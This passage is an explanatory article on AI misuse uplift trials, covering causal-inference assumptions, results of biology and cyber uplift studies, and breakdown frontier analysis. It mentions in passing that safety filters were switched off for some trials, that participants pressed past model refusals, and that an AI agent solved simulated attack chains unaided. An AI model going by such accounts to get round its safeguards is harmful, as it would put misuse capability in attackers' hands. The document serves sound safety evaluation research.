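# How much assumption violation would overturn an AI uplift trial? Breakdown frontiers for findings that a model does or does not aid misuse

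## What does an uplift trial measure, and what must be true for its answer to hold?

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, or arms, that attempt the same task. One arm can use the model, and the other gets a specified alternative, often the internet alone. In AI safety, the task usually stands in for a step towards serious harm, such as a laboratory technique needed to make a virus. Developers and governments consult the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

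An uplift trial's results support a conclusion only under certain assumptions, for example that nobody in the internet-only arm used a chatbot. In any real trial, some of these assumptions will be slightly false. A breakdown frontier shows how far several assumptions can fail at once before the conclusion no longer follows from the data. To draw one, a researcher first has to know what the trial estimates and which assumptions the estimate depends on.

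Uplift here means the change in performance that access to the model causes, compared with the stated alternative. It can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, points out that organisations use the term in conflicting ways. A paper from the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute meant help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

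### An invented trial

Suppose 200 biology students volunteer, and researchers randomly choose 100 of them to receive the model. The other 100 have only the internet. Each student tries to grow a batch of harmless cells within two weeks, and 30 succeed in the model group compared with 20 in the internet group. The difference in success rates is 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 30/20 = 1.5.

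When unaided success is rare, a large risk ratio can describe a small absolute change, so it helps to look at both the ratio and the difference. If 3% of the aided group and 2% of the unaided group succeeded, the risk ratio would also be 1.5, but the difference would be only one percentage point.

An uplift trial aims to learn about two potential outcomes for each student. Y(1) is the result the student would get with the model, and Y(0) is the result the same student would get without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the model on that student is Y(1) − Y(0). The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the formal idea of potential outcomes in 1923, according to *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008). Nobody ever sees both outcomes for one student. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that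 *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes as widely quoted.

Researchers therefore estimate the average effect instead, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over a group. This equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so the two averages can be estimated from different people. However, the average effect does not show who gained. Both mixes of students below would produce 30% success with the model and 20% without it.

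| Kind of student | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | One mix | Another mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| Succeeds only with the model | 1 | 0 | +1 | 10% | 25% |
| Succeeds only without the model | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% | 15% |
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 55% |

In one mix, a tenth of the students succeed only because they have the model, and nobody fails because of it. In the other, a quarter succeed only because they have the model, and 15% fail because of it. The average effect is 10 percentage points in both, and no amount of trial data of this kind would let us distinguish them.

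### Why draw names from a hat?

Suppose instead that the students choose for themselves whether to use the model, and that the model is useless. Half of the 200 have laboratory experience and succeed 40% of the time whatever tools they use, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. If 80 of the experienced students and 20 of the inexperienced ones pick the model, its users will succeed 34% of the time and everyone else 16%, an 18-point gap even though the model didn't help. Statisticians call this confounding, because experience affects both the choice and the result.

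Drawing names from a hat breaks the link, so each arm gets about 50 experienced students and both arms succeed about 25% of the time. It also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to record, such as patience. Neyman proved, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out, that if the potential outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random, the difference between the arms' averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. "Unbiased" means right on average over all possible draws, so in any single draw one arm may still get the more patient students.

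### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment determines who receives the model, but the 10-point difference measures the model's effect only if several other conditions also hold.

- Researchers see an outcome for everyone. The draw balances the people who enter the trial, and has no hold over who stays. In a real trial of laboratory skills, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomised 153 people, of whom 25 left early or missed too many sessions; the team counted them as not completing the work.
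- The control arm does not use the model. If it does, its success rate no longer estimates the average of Y(0), and a model that helps will look less helpful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the control arm's laptops and network, and 4 of 76 people still reported occasional use. (Students in the model arm who ignore the model are a different matter. Uplift is the effect of access, so their results belong in it.)
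- The model stays the same throughout. Otherwise "with the model" covers several treatments, and Y(1) has no single meaning.
- Participants do not affect each other. If one student's result could depend on what all 200 received, that student would have 2²⁰⁰ potential outcomes instead of two.
- The scoring is right. Scorers who do not know which arm a student was in cannot favour one, but they can still make mistakes, and a pass mark can miss the skill that matters.
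- The people and tasks stand for those the decision concerns. The 10 points may be exactly right about biology students growing harmless cells and wrong about someone trying to make a weapon.

### From the volunteers to other people

*Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) splits the gap between a study's estimate and the true effect in a wider population into two parts. Imbalance comes from differences between the two arms, and selection comes from differences between the people in the study and those outside it. Random assignment removes imbalance on average but does not reduce selection. In one of the paper's examples, a breast cancer trial, the 237 women were an unusual group of patients because they had all agreed to randomly assigned treatment and could travel to the US National Institutes of Health for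 follow-up.

For an uplift trial, the wider group is the people who might try to misuse the model, since the decision is about them. They are the target population. Even if the trial is flawless, the average effect among them can differ from the average effect among volunteers. A researcher can draw conclusions about the target population in two ways, each of which needs its own assumption.

One route carries the trial's result across. Let X stand for a person's recorded traits, such as age and training, and let S be 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people in another data source that represents the target population. Exchangeability across studies is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, potential outcomes do not depend on which of the two a person was in:

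(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ S | X

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people who share". To estimate only the average effect, it is enough that, for each set of traits, the average of Y(1) is the same in the trial and the target population, and so is the average of Y(0). The trial must also have included people with every combination of traits that occurs in the target population, since otherwise it provides no estimate for the missing combinations.

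Exchangeability fails if volunteers and attackers with the same recorded characteristics differ in, say, persistence, and persistent people get more out of a model. It can also fail because of the trial itself. *Using the target trial framework for combining information* (2026) discusses "trial engagement" effects, which come from the activities and procedures of taking part. A student with a stocked laboratory and scheduled sessions works under different conditions from someone working alone, and researchers sometimes cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of being in a study.

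The other route skips the trial and uses records of ordinary life, such as usage logs, which show how people used a model when nobody assigned it at random. To yield an effect the records have to cover comparable people who went without the model as well. Let T be 1 for people who chose the model and 0 for those who did not. No unmeasured confounding is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, users and non-users have the same potential outcomes:

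(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ T | X, S = 0

The useless model appeared to give an 18-point gain because this assumption was violated. Recording every student's laboratory experience would have fixed the comparison, because users and non-users with the same experience succeeded equally often. Recording every difference that matters is harder.

Carrying the trial's result to the target population assumes exchangeability, and estimating the effect from the records alone assumes no unmeasured confounding. A finding about the trial's own volunteers needs neither assumption. Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion*, separate the requirements in the same way, and apply the rules against interference and hidden versions of the treatment to both sources. "Data fusion" means estimating one effect from a trial and observational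 records together. If the trial and the records disagree about people with the same traits, at least one assumption is false, but the disagreement does not show which, as *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) notes. Both may be false, which Lanners, Rudin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Fusion for Partial Identification of Causal Effects*, call common in practice.

### More volunteers cure only one kind of error

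A different random draw would have given a different gap between the arms. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 10-point gap runs from about −2 to 22, so the invented trial is compatible with no uplift. A larger trial would reduce this sampling error. With 10,000 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 11.

Error from a false assumption does not yield. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which fades as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large it gets. Better data can reduce them; more of the same data cannot. His main example is missing outcomes. Suppose a tenth of the model arm leaves before anyone scores them, and 30% of those who stay succeed. The success rate for the whole arm is

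(30% × 0.9) + (unknown rate × 0.1)

and the unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The true figure therefore lies between 27% and 37%. That range is ten points wide with 100 people in the arm and ten points wide with 10,000, by which time sampling error has shrunk to almost nothing. A larger trial recruits more people who finish and more people who leave.

In a sense every trial is missing half its data, since we observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes. Manski treats this as the one case where researchers agree that missing data are harmless, because in an ideal experiment random assignment determines which outcome is missing, regardless of what that outcome would have been. But dropout isn't randomly assigned. Students may leave because the cells they are growing keep dying, in which case the missing results are mostly failures.

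An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error and is calculated as if the trial's assumptions hold. If some control participants gained access to the model, a very large trial would still produce a very narrow interval, but it would be centered on the wrong value.

### Which assumptions AI models strain most

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The interviews covered 16 studies, of which all but one were randomised with at least two arms and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. They sorted the difficulties reported by the kind of validity each threatens. Construct validity is the match between what a study used (this model, these tasks, these participants) and what it was meant to examine. Internal validity is whether the assumptions behind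 a causal effect hold inside the study. External validity is whether the effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. They also rated how specific each difficulty is to language models.

| Difficulty | Validity at stake | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the trial | Construct, internal | Native to language models |
| Choosing what the control arm may use | Construct | Known, usual remedies inadequate |
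| Spillover between participants, and control-arm use | Internal | Known, usual remedies inadequate |
| Uneven and growing skill with AI | Internal, external | Known, usual remedies inadequate |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Known, usual remedies inadequate |
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | Construct | Known, usual remedies mostly adequate |
| Recruiting people like those of concern | External | Known, usual remedies mostly adequate |
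| Thin documentation | External | Known, usual remedies mostly adequate |
| Applying results to other models and later dates | External | Known, usual remedies mostly adequate |

Only the problem of models changing during a trial received the top rating. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a company can change a model, its safety filters or its tools overnight without telling anyone. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, though its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the model arm at once, the comparison between arms can still be valid, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same arm have received different treatments.

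Control participants using the treatment is an old problem in trials, but it is worse in AI uplift trials. A patient in the control arm of a drug trial will probably never get hold of the drug, as one interviewee observed, while a participant in an internet-only arm can open a chatbot in a few clicks. Researchers also pay participants for success because real attackers would be motivated, and strong incentives give control participants a reason to cheat.

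People's skill with AI changes over time, which complicates an uplift trial. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but possibly a good deal for the same person six months later. A trial of complete beginners could therefore correctly find no uplift, but that finding could be out of date within months.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a fourth kind of validity, statistical conclusion validity, which covers sampling error. Paskov and colleagues leave it out because the practitioners' complaints concerned how to define, identify and generalise effects, not how to estimate them. That is some evidence that people who run these trials worry mainly about assumption error. Sampling error can still be large. The median study they discussed had 110 participants, and a trial of that size with the invented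 trial's success rates would give an interval from about −6 to 26 points.

The interviews don't measure how much any of these problems shifts a result. Sixteen people, mostly American and only one of them at an AI company, described what they had found difficult. The team then rated the problems by how new it judged them to be, but a familiar problem can do more damage than a new one. Untested routes to harm are one such familiar problem. A finding of uplift on one route holds whatever happens on the others, but an interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the rest.

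The rating for recruitment implies that the usual remedies mostly work, which is hard to accept where misuse is the concern. Paskov and colleagues themselves write that researchers in many safety studies cannot recruit the people of greatest interest and must use students or professionals whose motives differ. The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the volunteers who resemble the target population. That requires knowing the makeup of that population, and nobody has population-wide data on would-be attackers.

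## What have misuse uplift trials found so far?

The main public uplift trials tested people with little expertise, and their results are mixed. Novices with AI models did far better than novices without them on biology problems done at a computer. In a laboratory and on simulated cyberattacks, most of the differences were small or too uncertain to tell from chance. The newest models in any of these trials came out in August 2025.

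### In the laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues ran it for the research group Active Site. Most of their 153 volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. For eight weeks, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The 77 people in the model arm had the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff told everyone what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The scorers did not know which arm a sample came from.

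The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people completed all three with models and five did so without.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
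| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The risk ratio of 0.79 reflects a difference of one person. Its interval is so wide that the result is consistent with the model more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

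The trial was too small to settle the question, though that was hard to foresee. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they assumed. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the three tasks without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the team calculates, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, from about 7% to 12%, so it would have missed such an effect roughly two times in three. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, to about 17%.

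Given five successes in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed 13 to pass the trial's significance test. Only 12 people in the model arm succeeded at assembling DNA, so even if all 12 had finished everything else, the arm would have been one success short.

DNA assembly was also where the models helped least. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

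The strongest evidence for uplift in this trial comes from cell growing, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time. But the team tested four tasks and did not correct for the number of tests. With four independent tests, at least one would give a P value that low by chance about one time in five. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), but this partly reflects the same evidence, because anyone who stayed to the end without succeeding was counted as having taken the whole period.

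After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis, which estimates each task's effect while pulling it towards the average of the rest. For the three central tasks it gives a risk ratio of 1.32. The 95% credible interval, which is the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value if the analysis's assumptions hold, runs from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of the same kind the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the raw result by coincidence.)

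The 1.42 is a prediction for a task that nobody attempted, based on five tasks whose ratios range from 0.85 to 1.58. Hong and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence against average effects larger than about 2.6 times. That seems reasonable for these volunteers and models, provided that the five tasks are representative of others.

Results for partial progress point in the same direction. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model arm was ahead on 21 of them. In a further Bayesian analysis, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps come in sequence, so if more people in one arm start a task, more will tend to reach each later step.

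According to a co-author's post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the main result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk. The post adds that the internet arm measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A trial can therefore narrow the range of plausible base rates even if it can't precisely estimate a model's effect.

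A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result more favourable to uplift, but it is much weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure using bacteria, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with the internet only. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable would still happen by chance about 26% of the time.

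After a second attempt, the pilot's reported totals are four successes out of five with the model and three out of five without it, but the counts for the control group add up to two. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck in either group, so some of the successes were partly due to human advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

### At a computer

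Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the clearest finding of uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices written questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either several leading models or the internet without AI.

The headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio, which compares accuracy directly, is nearer 3.5. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval for the odds ratio is well above 1.

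On questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts working without AI scored 22.2%. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many of these novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so this result is weak evidence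 that novices can improve on a model's answers.

The effective sample is also smaller than 57 people, because ten of them made nearly 400 of the roughly 450 attempts, going by the study's allocation of tasks. These ten, who had degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered all the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, to do coding tasks with or without models.

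Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but alternating between conditions isn't random assignment. A participant may use something learned from a model to answer the next question without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. Most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to think nobody cheated. The lack of a bonus may also have given people less reason to persist without a model, which would make the uplift look larger.

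One long virology task showed no uplift. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All participants had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit a model could have provided. If so, the same model can produce large or negligible uplift depending on what resources the control group has.

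People with access to AI models don't always do better on computer-based tasks than people without it, as a trial of cyberattack skills shows. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks. Each attack was a series of linked challenges that ran from start to finish. Half the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

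Most differences in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Very few participants finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to models raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and the small sample justifies their caution. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each arm would contain about 39 novices. The 95% interval around an 18-point gap would extend between 15 and 22 points in each direction, depending on how many novices succeeded unaided.

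Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. Random assignment doesn't protect these comparisons, because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps weaker novices finish, the finishers in the AI arm will be less skilled on average than those in the other arm.

Novices gained the most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people enough skill or encouragement to get started and keep going. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where more people with models than without began each task.

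### Why the findings point different ways

| Trial | Setting | What counts as success | Newest models | Change with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | Completing three central tasks | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | Growing cells | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | +13.6 points |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory | Completing a procedure at the first attempt | OpenAI o1 | +40 points (two people) |
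| Zhang and colleagues | Computer | Accuracy on biology tests | Claude Opus 4 | About +12 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Computer | Completing the easiest attack chain | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | +18 points for novices, +5 for technical participants |

These trials differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributes to their results. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people and the same models several kinds of task. Still, some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

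The difficulty of hands-on work may explain some of the lack of clear uplift, but it cannot explain all of it. A chatbot can answer questions about how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognise them. In the Active Site trial, people in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that they needed to see things done. But the cyber trial involved no laboratory work and still found little clear uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) also found frequent wrong advice in the Active Site transcripts.

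The definition of success probably matters more. A model can supply the entire answer to a test question, but a person doing a multi-step task has to succeed at every step, including those where the model doesn't help. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and an unaided novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, close to the rate in Active Site's internet arm. If a model doubles the chance at one step to 80% and doesn't change the others, the chance of finishing also doubles, to 12.8%, but in an arm of 77 people that means about five extra successes. The Active Site trial had only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. A trial of the whole task could therefore easily miss a large benefit on part of it.

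The share of people who succeed unaided also limits how large a trial's risk ratio can be. More than half of Active Site's internet arm succeeded at growing cells, so the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. On Zhang and colleagues' tests, where only 5% succeeded unaided, it could have reached 20. Active Site's 1.25 for growing cells is a risk ratio, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.79, while Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is an odds ratio. Comparing 1.25 with 4.16 therefore overstates the difference between the two findings, though a real difference remains.

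Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a task that most people complete unaided leaves little room for uplift. The Active Site and RAND trials show the risk of this approach, which is that a trial provides very little information about the model if almost nobody in either arm finishes. A useful task has to be one that people can complete only with the model, and researchers can't know in advance which tasks those are. Active Site's pilot runs and expert advice both made the work look easier than it was.

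The trials also differed in the kind of access participants had to a model. Active Site switched off the safety filters. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and two in five of those had to follow up at least three times. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, but the notes of 89.6% of participants showed no sign of difficulty getting round the safeguards. A trial with refusals measures the uplift from a model together with its safeguards. This is the right quantity if attackers will face the same safeguards, but it underestimates the uplift if they can remove them.

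The METR post points out that a trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it. The gap between Zhang and colleagues' novices and the models working alone suggests that practice, or more trust in the model, could raise uplift even if the model stayed the same.

However, the technology has changed a great deal. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR's post. Participants got the three developers' new models as they were released, so they had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same laboratory work.

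The cyber results have become outdated fastest. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team used Claude Code to attempt the challenges from the team's own earlier trial. Claude Code is a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer and work through a task by itself. Using two Anthropic models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

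Sperisen and colleagues had no control group and tested no novices, so their work does not estimate uplift. But hardly anyone in the earlier trial finished the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. A novice who can install the tool and leave it running should now do far better on those challenges than either arm did.

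## What is a breakdown frontier?

The intervals around those trial results allow only for sampling error, while breakdown analysis deals with error from false assumptions. A researcher starts from a conclusion, such as "the model helps", and works out how badly an assumption would have to fail before the data stopped supporting that conclusion. The answer is a number, called the breakdown point, when one assumption is relaxed, and a curve, called the breakdown frontier, when two are.

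*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) develops the theory for studies where assignment may not be fully random. For a randomised trial, the axes must represent different assumptions, but the method is easiest to follow in the paper's original setting.

### One assumption gives a point

In another version of the invented trial, the 200 students choose their own tools instead of being assigned them. A hundred choose the model, and 30 of them succeed. The other hundred choose the internet alone, and 20 succeed. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the average effect is again 10 percentage points.

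To relax the assumption by degrees, the researcher needs a number for how far it fails. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence*, proposed one called c. With T again marking who chose the model and X their recorded traits, the choice is "c-dependent" on the potential outcomes if

|P(T = 1 | Y(j) = y, X = x) − P(T = 1 | X = x)| ≤ c

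for every outcome y, every set of traits x, and both j = 1 (with the model) and j = 0 (without it). P means probability. The term after the minus sign is the share of people with those traits who chose the model, which the data show. The term before it is the share among those who would also get the result y, which nobody can observe. When c is 0 the two are equal, so there is no unmeasured confounding. When c is 0.05 and half the students chose the model, knowing how a student would do could move the chance that this student chose it to anywhere between 45% and 55%.

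Once c is above zero, the data give only a range for the effect. The 30 successes with the model are 15% of all 200 students. They are the students who would succeed with the model and also chose it. Dividing 15% by the chance that such a student chose the model therefore gives the share of all students who would succeed with it. That chance lies between 0.5 − c and 0.5 + c, so, for small c and success rates below a half,

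0.15 / (0.5 + c) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ 0.15 / (0.5 − c)

0.10 / (0.5 + c) ≤ P(Y(0) = 1) ≤ 0.10 / (0.5 − c)

The lowest possible average effect is the lower limit for Y(1) minus the upper limit for Y(0). At c = 0.05, that is 27.3% − 22.2%, or about 5 percentage points.

| c | Lowest average effect | Highest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.05 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.20 | −12 | 36 |
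| 0.50 (no assumption) | −45 | 55 |

The conclusion that the model helps on average breaks down at c = 0.10, where the range first includes zero. If the model had no effect, the same 50 students would have succeeded whatever they chose. Of those 50, 30 (60%) chose the model, compared with 50% of students overall. That 10-point difference, which corresponds to c = 0.10, would explain the whole result.

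Stronger claims break down at smaller values of c. The claim that the model adds at least 5 points fails just above c = 0.05, while the claim that it does not cut success by more than 10 points holds until about 0.19. The weaker claim holds wherever the stronger one does, because an effect of at least 5 points is also above −10. A researcher can make almost any conclusion robust by weakening it enough, so the claim has to be one that somebody cares about.

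### A second assumption gives a curve

Suppose the conclusion is that no more than a fifth of students succeed only because they have the model. We cannot tell from the average effect whether this is true, because the two mixes of students described earlier had the same average effect but different shares of students who gained.

To determine the share of students who gain, the researcher needs an assumption about how each person's two potential outcomes are related. A common one is rank invariance, which means that people would rank in the same order with the model as without it. When the only outcomes are success and failure and the model raises the success rate, rank invariance implies that nobody fails because of the model, so exactly 10% of the students gain.

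Masten and Poirier relax this by supposing that rank invariance holds for some people and may fail in any way at all for the rest. Call the share for whom it may fail r (they write t). In the invented study, let u be the upper limit for P(Y(1) = 1) and l the lower limit for P(Y(0) = 1). Where ranks hold, at most u − l of the students gain. Where they may not, everyone who succeeds with the model could be someone who would have failed without it, so the share could be as high as u. Weighting the two groups by their size gives a maximum of

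(1 − r)(u − l) + r·u = u − (1 − r)·l

Setting this equal to 20% and solving for r at each value of c gives the frontier.

| c | Largest r at which the conclusion still follows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 27% |
| 0.07 | 15% |
| 0.09 | 2% |

The combinations on or below this curve make up the robust region. Above it, the conclusion may still be true, but the data no longer establish it.

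Testing each assumption separately would make the conclusion look more robust than it is. With no confounding, the conclusion holds even if rank invariance fails for half the students, and with perfect rank invariance, c can be as high as 0.093. But at c = 0.07, the conclusion fails once r passes 15%. A combination of c = 0.07 and r = 30% would therefore overturn it, even though each value is within its separate limit.

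The curve does not show which combination is the true one. Acerenza and Rosas (2026), who apply the method to estimates of firms' efficiency in *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, similarly describe the frontier as a summary of robustness, not a way to choose parameter values.

### The six steps

Masten and Poirier divide the work into six steps.

1. Choose the quantity of interest.
2. State baseline assumptions under which the data would fix its value exactly.
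3. Give each assumption a sensitivity parameter that runs from zero, where the assumption holds, to a value at which nothing remains of it. A larger value must allow everything that a smaller one does.
4. Work out the bounds on the quantity for every combination of parameters.
5. State a conclusion and find the combinations at which the bounds stop supporting it.
6. Estimate that frontier from the sample, with an allowance for sampling error.

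Steps 4 to 6 are mathematics, but step 3 needs judgement because there are many ways to measure how far an assumption fails. Masten and Poirier acknowledge that a conclusion can be robust on one measure and fragile on another. They also choose parameters that a researcher can vary separately, so that relaxing one assumption does not limit how far the other can fail.

Their own case has a treatment that people either get or do not get and an outcome that varies continuously, such as a wage. The bounds then work rank by rank. Let Q(τ | j, x) be the wage at rank τ among people with traits x who actually got treatment j, and let p be the share of people with those traits who got it. If everyone with those traits had got treatment j, the wage at rank τ would lie between

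Q(τ − (c/p)·min{τ, 1 − τ} | j, x) and Q(τ + (c/p)·min{τ, 1 − τ} | j, x)

as long as c is smaller than the share in either group. With c = 0.05 and half the people treated, for example, the median wage under treatment could be anything from the 45th to the 55th percentile of the wages seen among treated people. To find the lowest average effect, the researcher subtracts the upper limit without treatment from the lower limit with it at every rank, then averages over ranks and traits.

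Masten and Poirier study two conclusions. The first is that the average effect is at least some value μ. The average does not depend on how each person's two outcomes pair up, so rank invariance is irrelevant to it and the frontier is a vertical line at the breakdown point for c. The second is that at least a share q of people benefit, P(Y(1) > Y(0)) ≥ q. This conclusion depends on both assumptions, and its frontier slopes downwards. The robust region for claiming both conclusions together is the overlap of their separate robust regions.

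### Child soldiers and wages

Their example comes from northern Uganda, where a rebel group forcibly recruited tens of thousands of young people during a twenty-year war. Chris Blattman and Jeannie Annan, who led the survey, argued that abduction was close to random. Former rebel leaders said they raided whatever homesteads they came across at night. Abducted youths also resembled the others in most recorded traits, except for year of birth and household size.

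Masten and Poirier analyze data on 448 young men with wages, 160 of whom the rebels had not abducted. The treatment is avoiding abduction. After adjustment for age and household size, the men who avoided abduction earned roughly 23% more (0.21 on a log scale, with a standard error of 0.11). The breakdown point for the claim that avoiding abduction did not lower wages on average is c = 0.041.

To judge whether 0.041 is large, they look at how much the estimated chance of escaping abduction shifts when they leave out a recorded trait. Leaving out age shifts it by up to 0.063, and leaving out household size by up to 0.040. An unrecorded trait that mattered as much as age could overturn the claim, so they conclude that it is not robust.

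For the share who benefit, the estimate under both baseline assumptions is 67%, with a lower confidence limit of 48%. The frontiers show how much of that depends on the assumptions:

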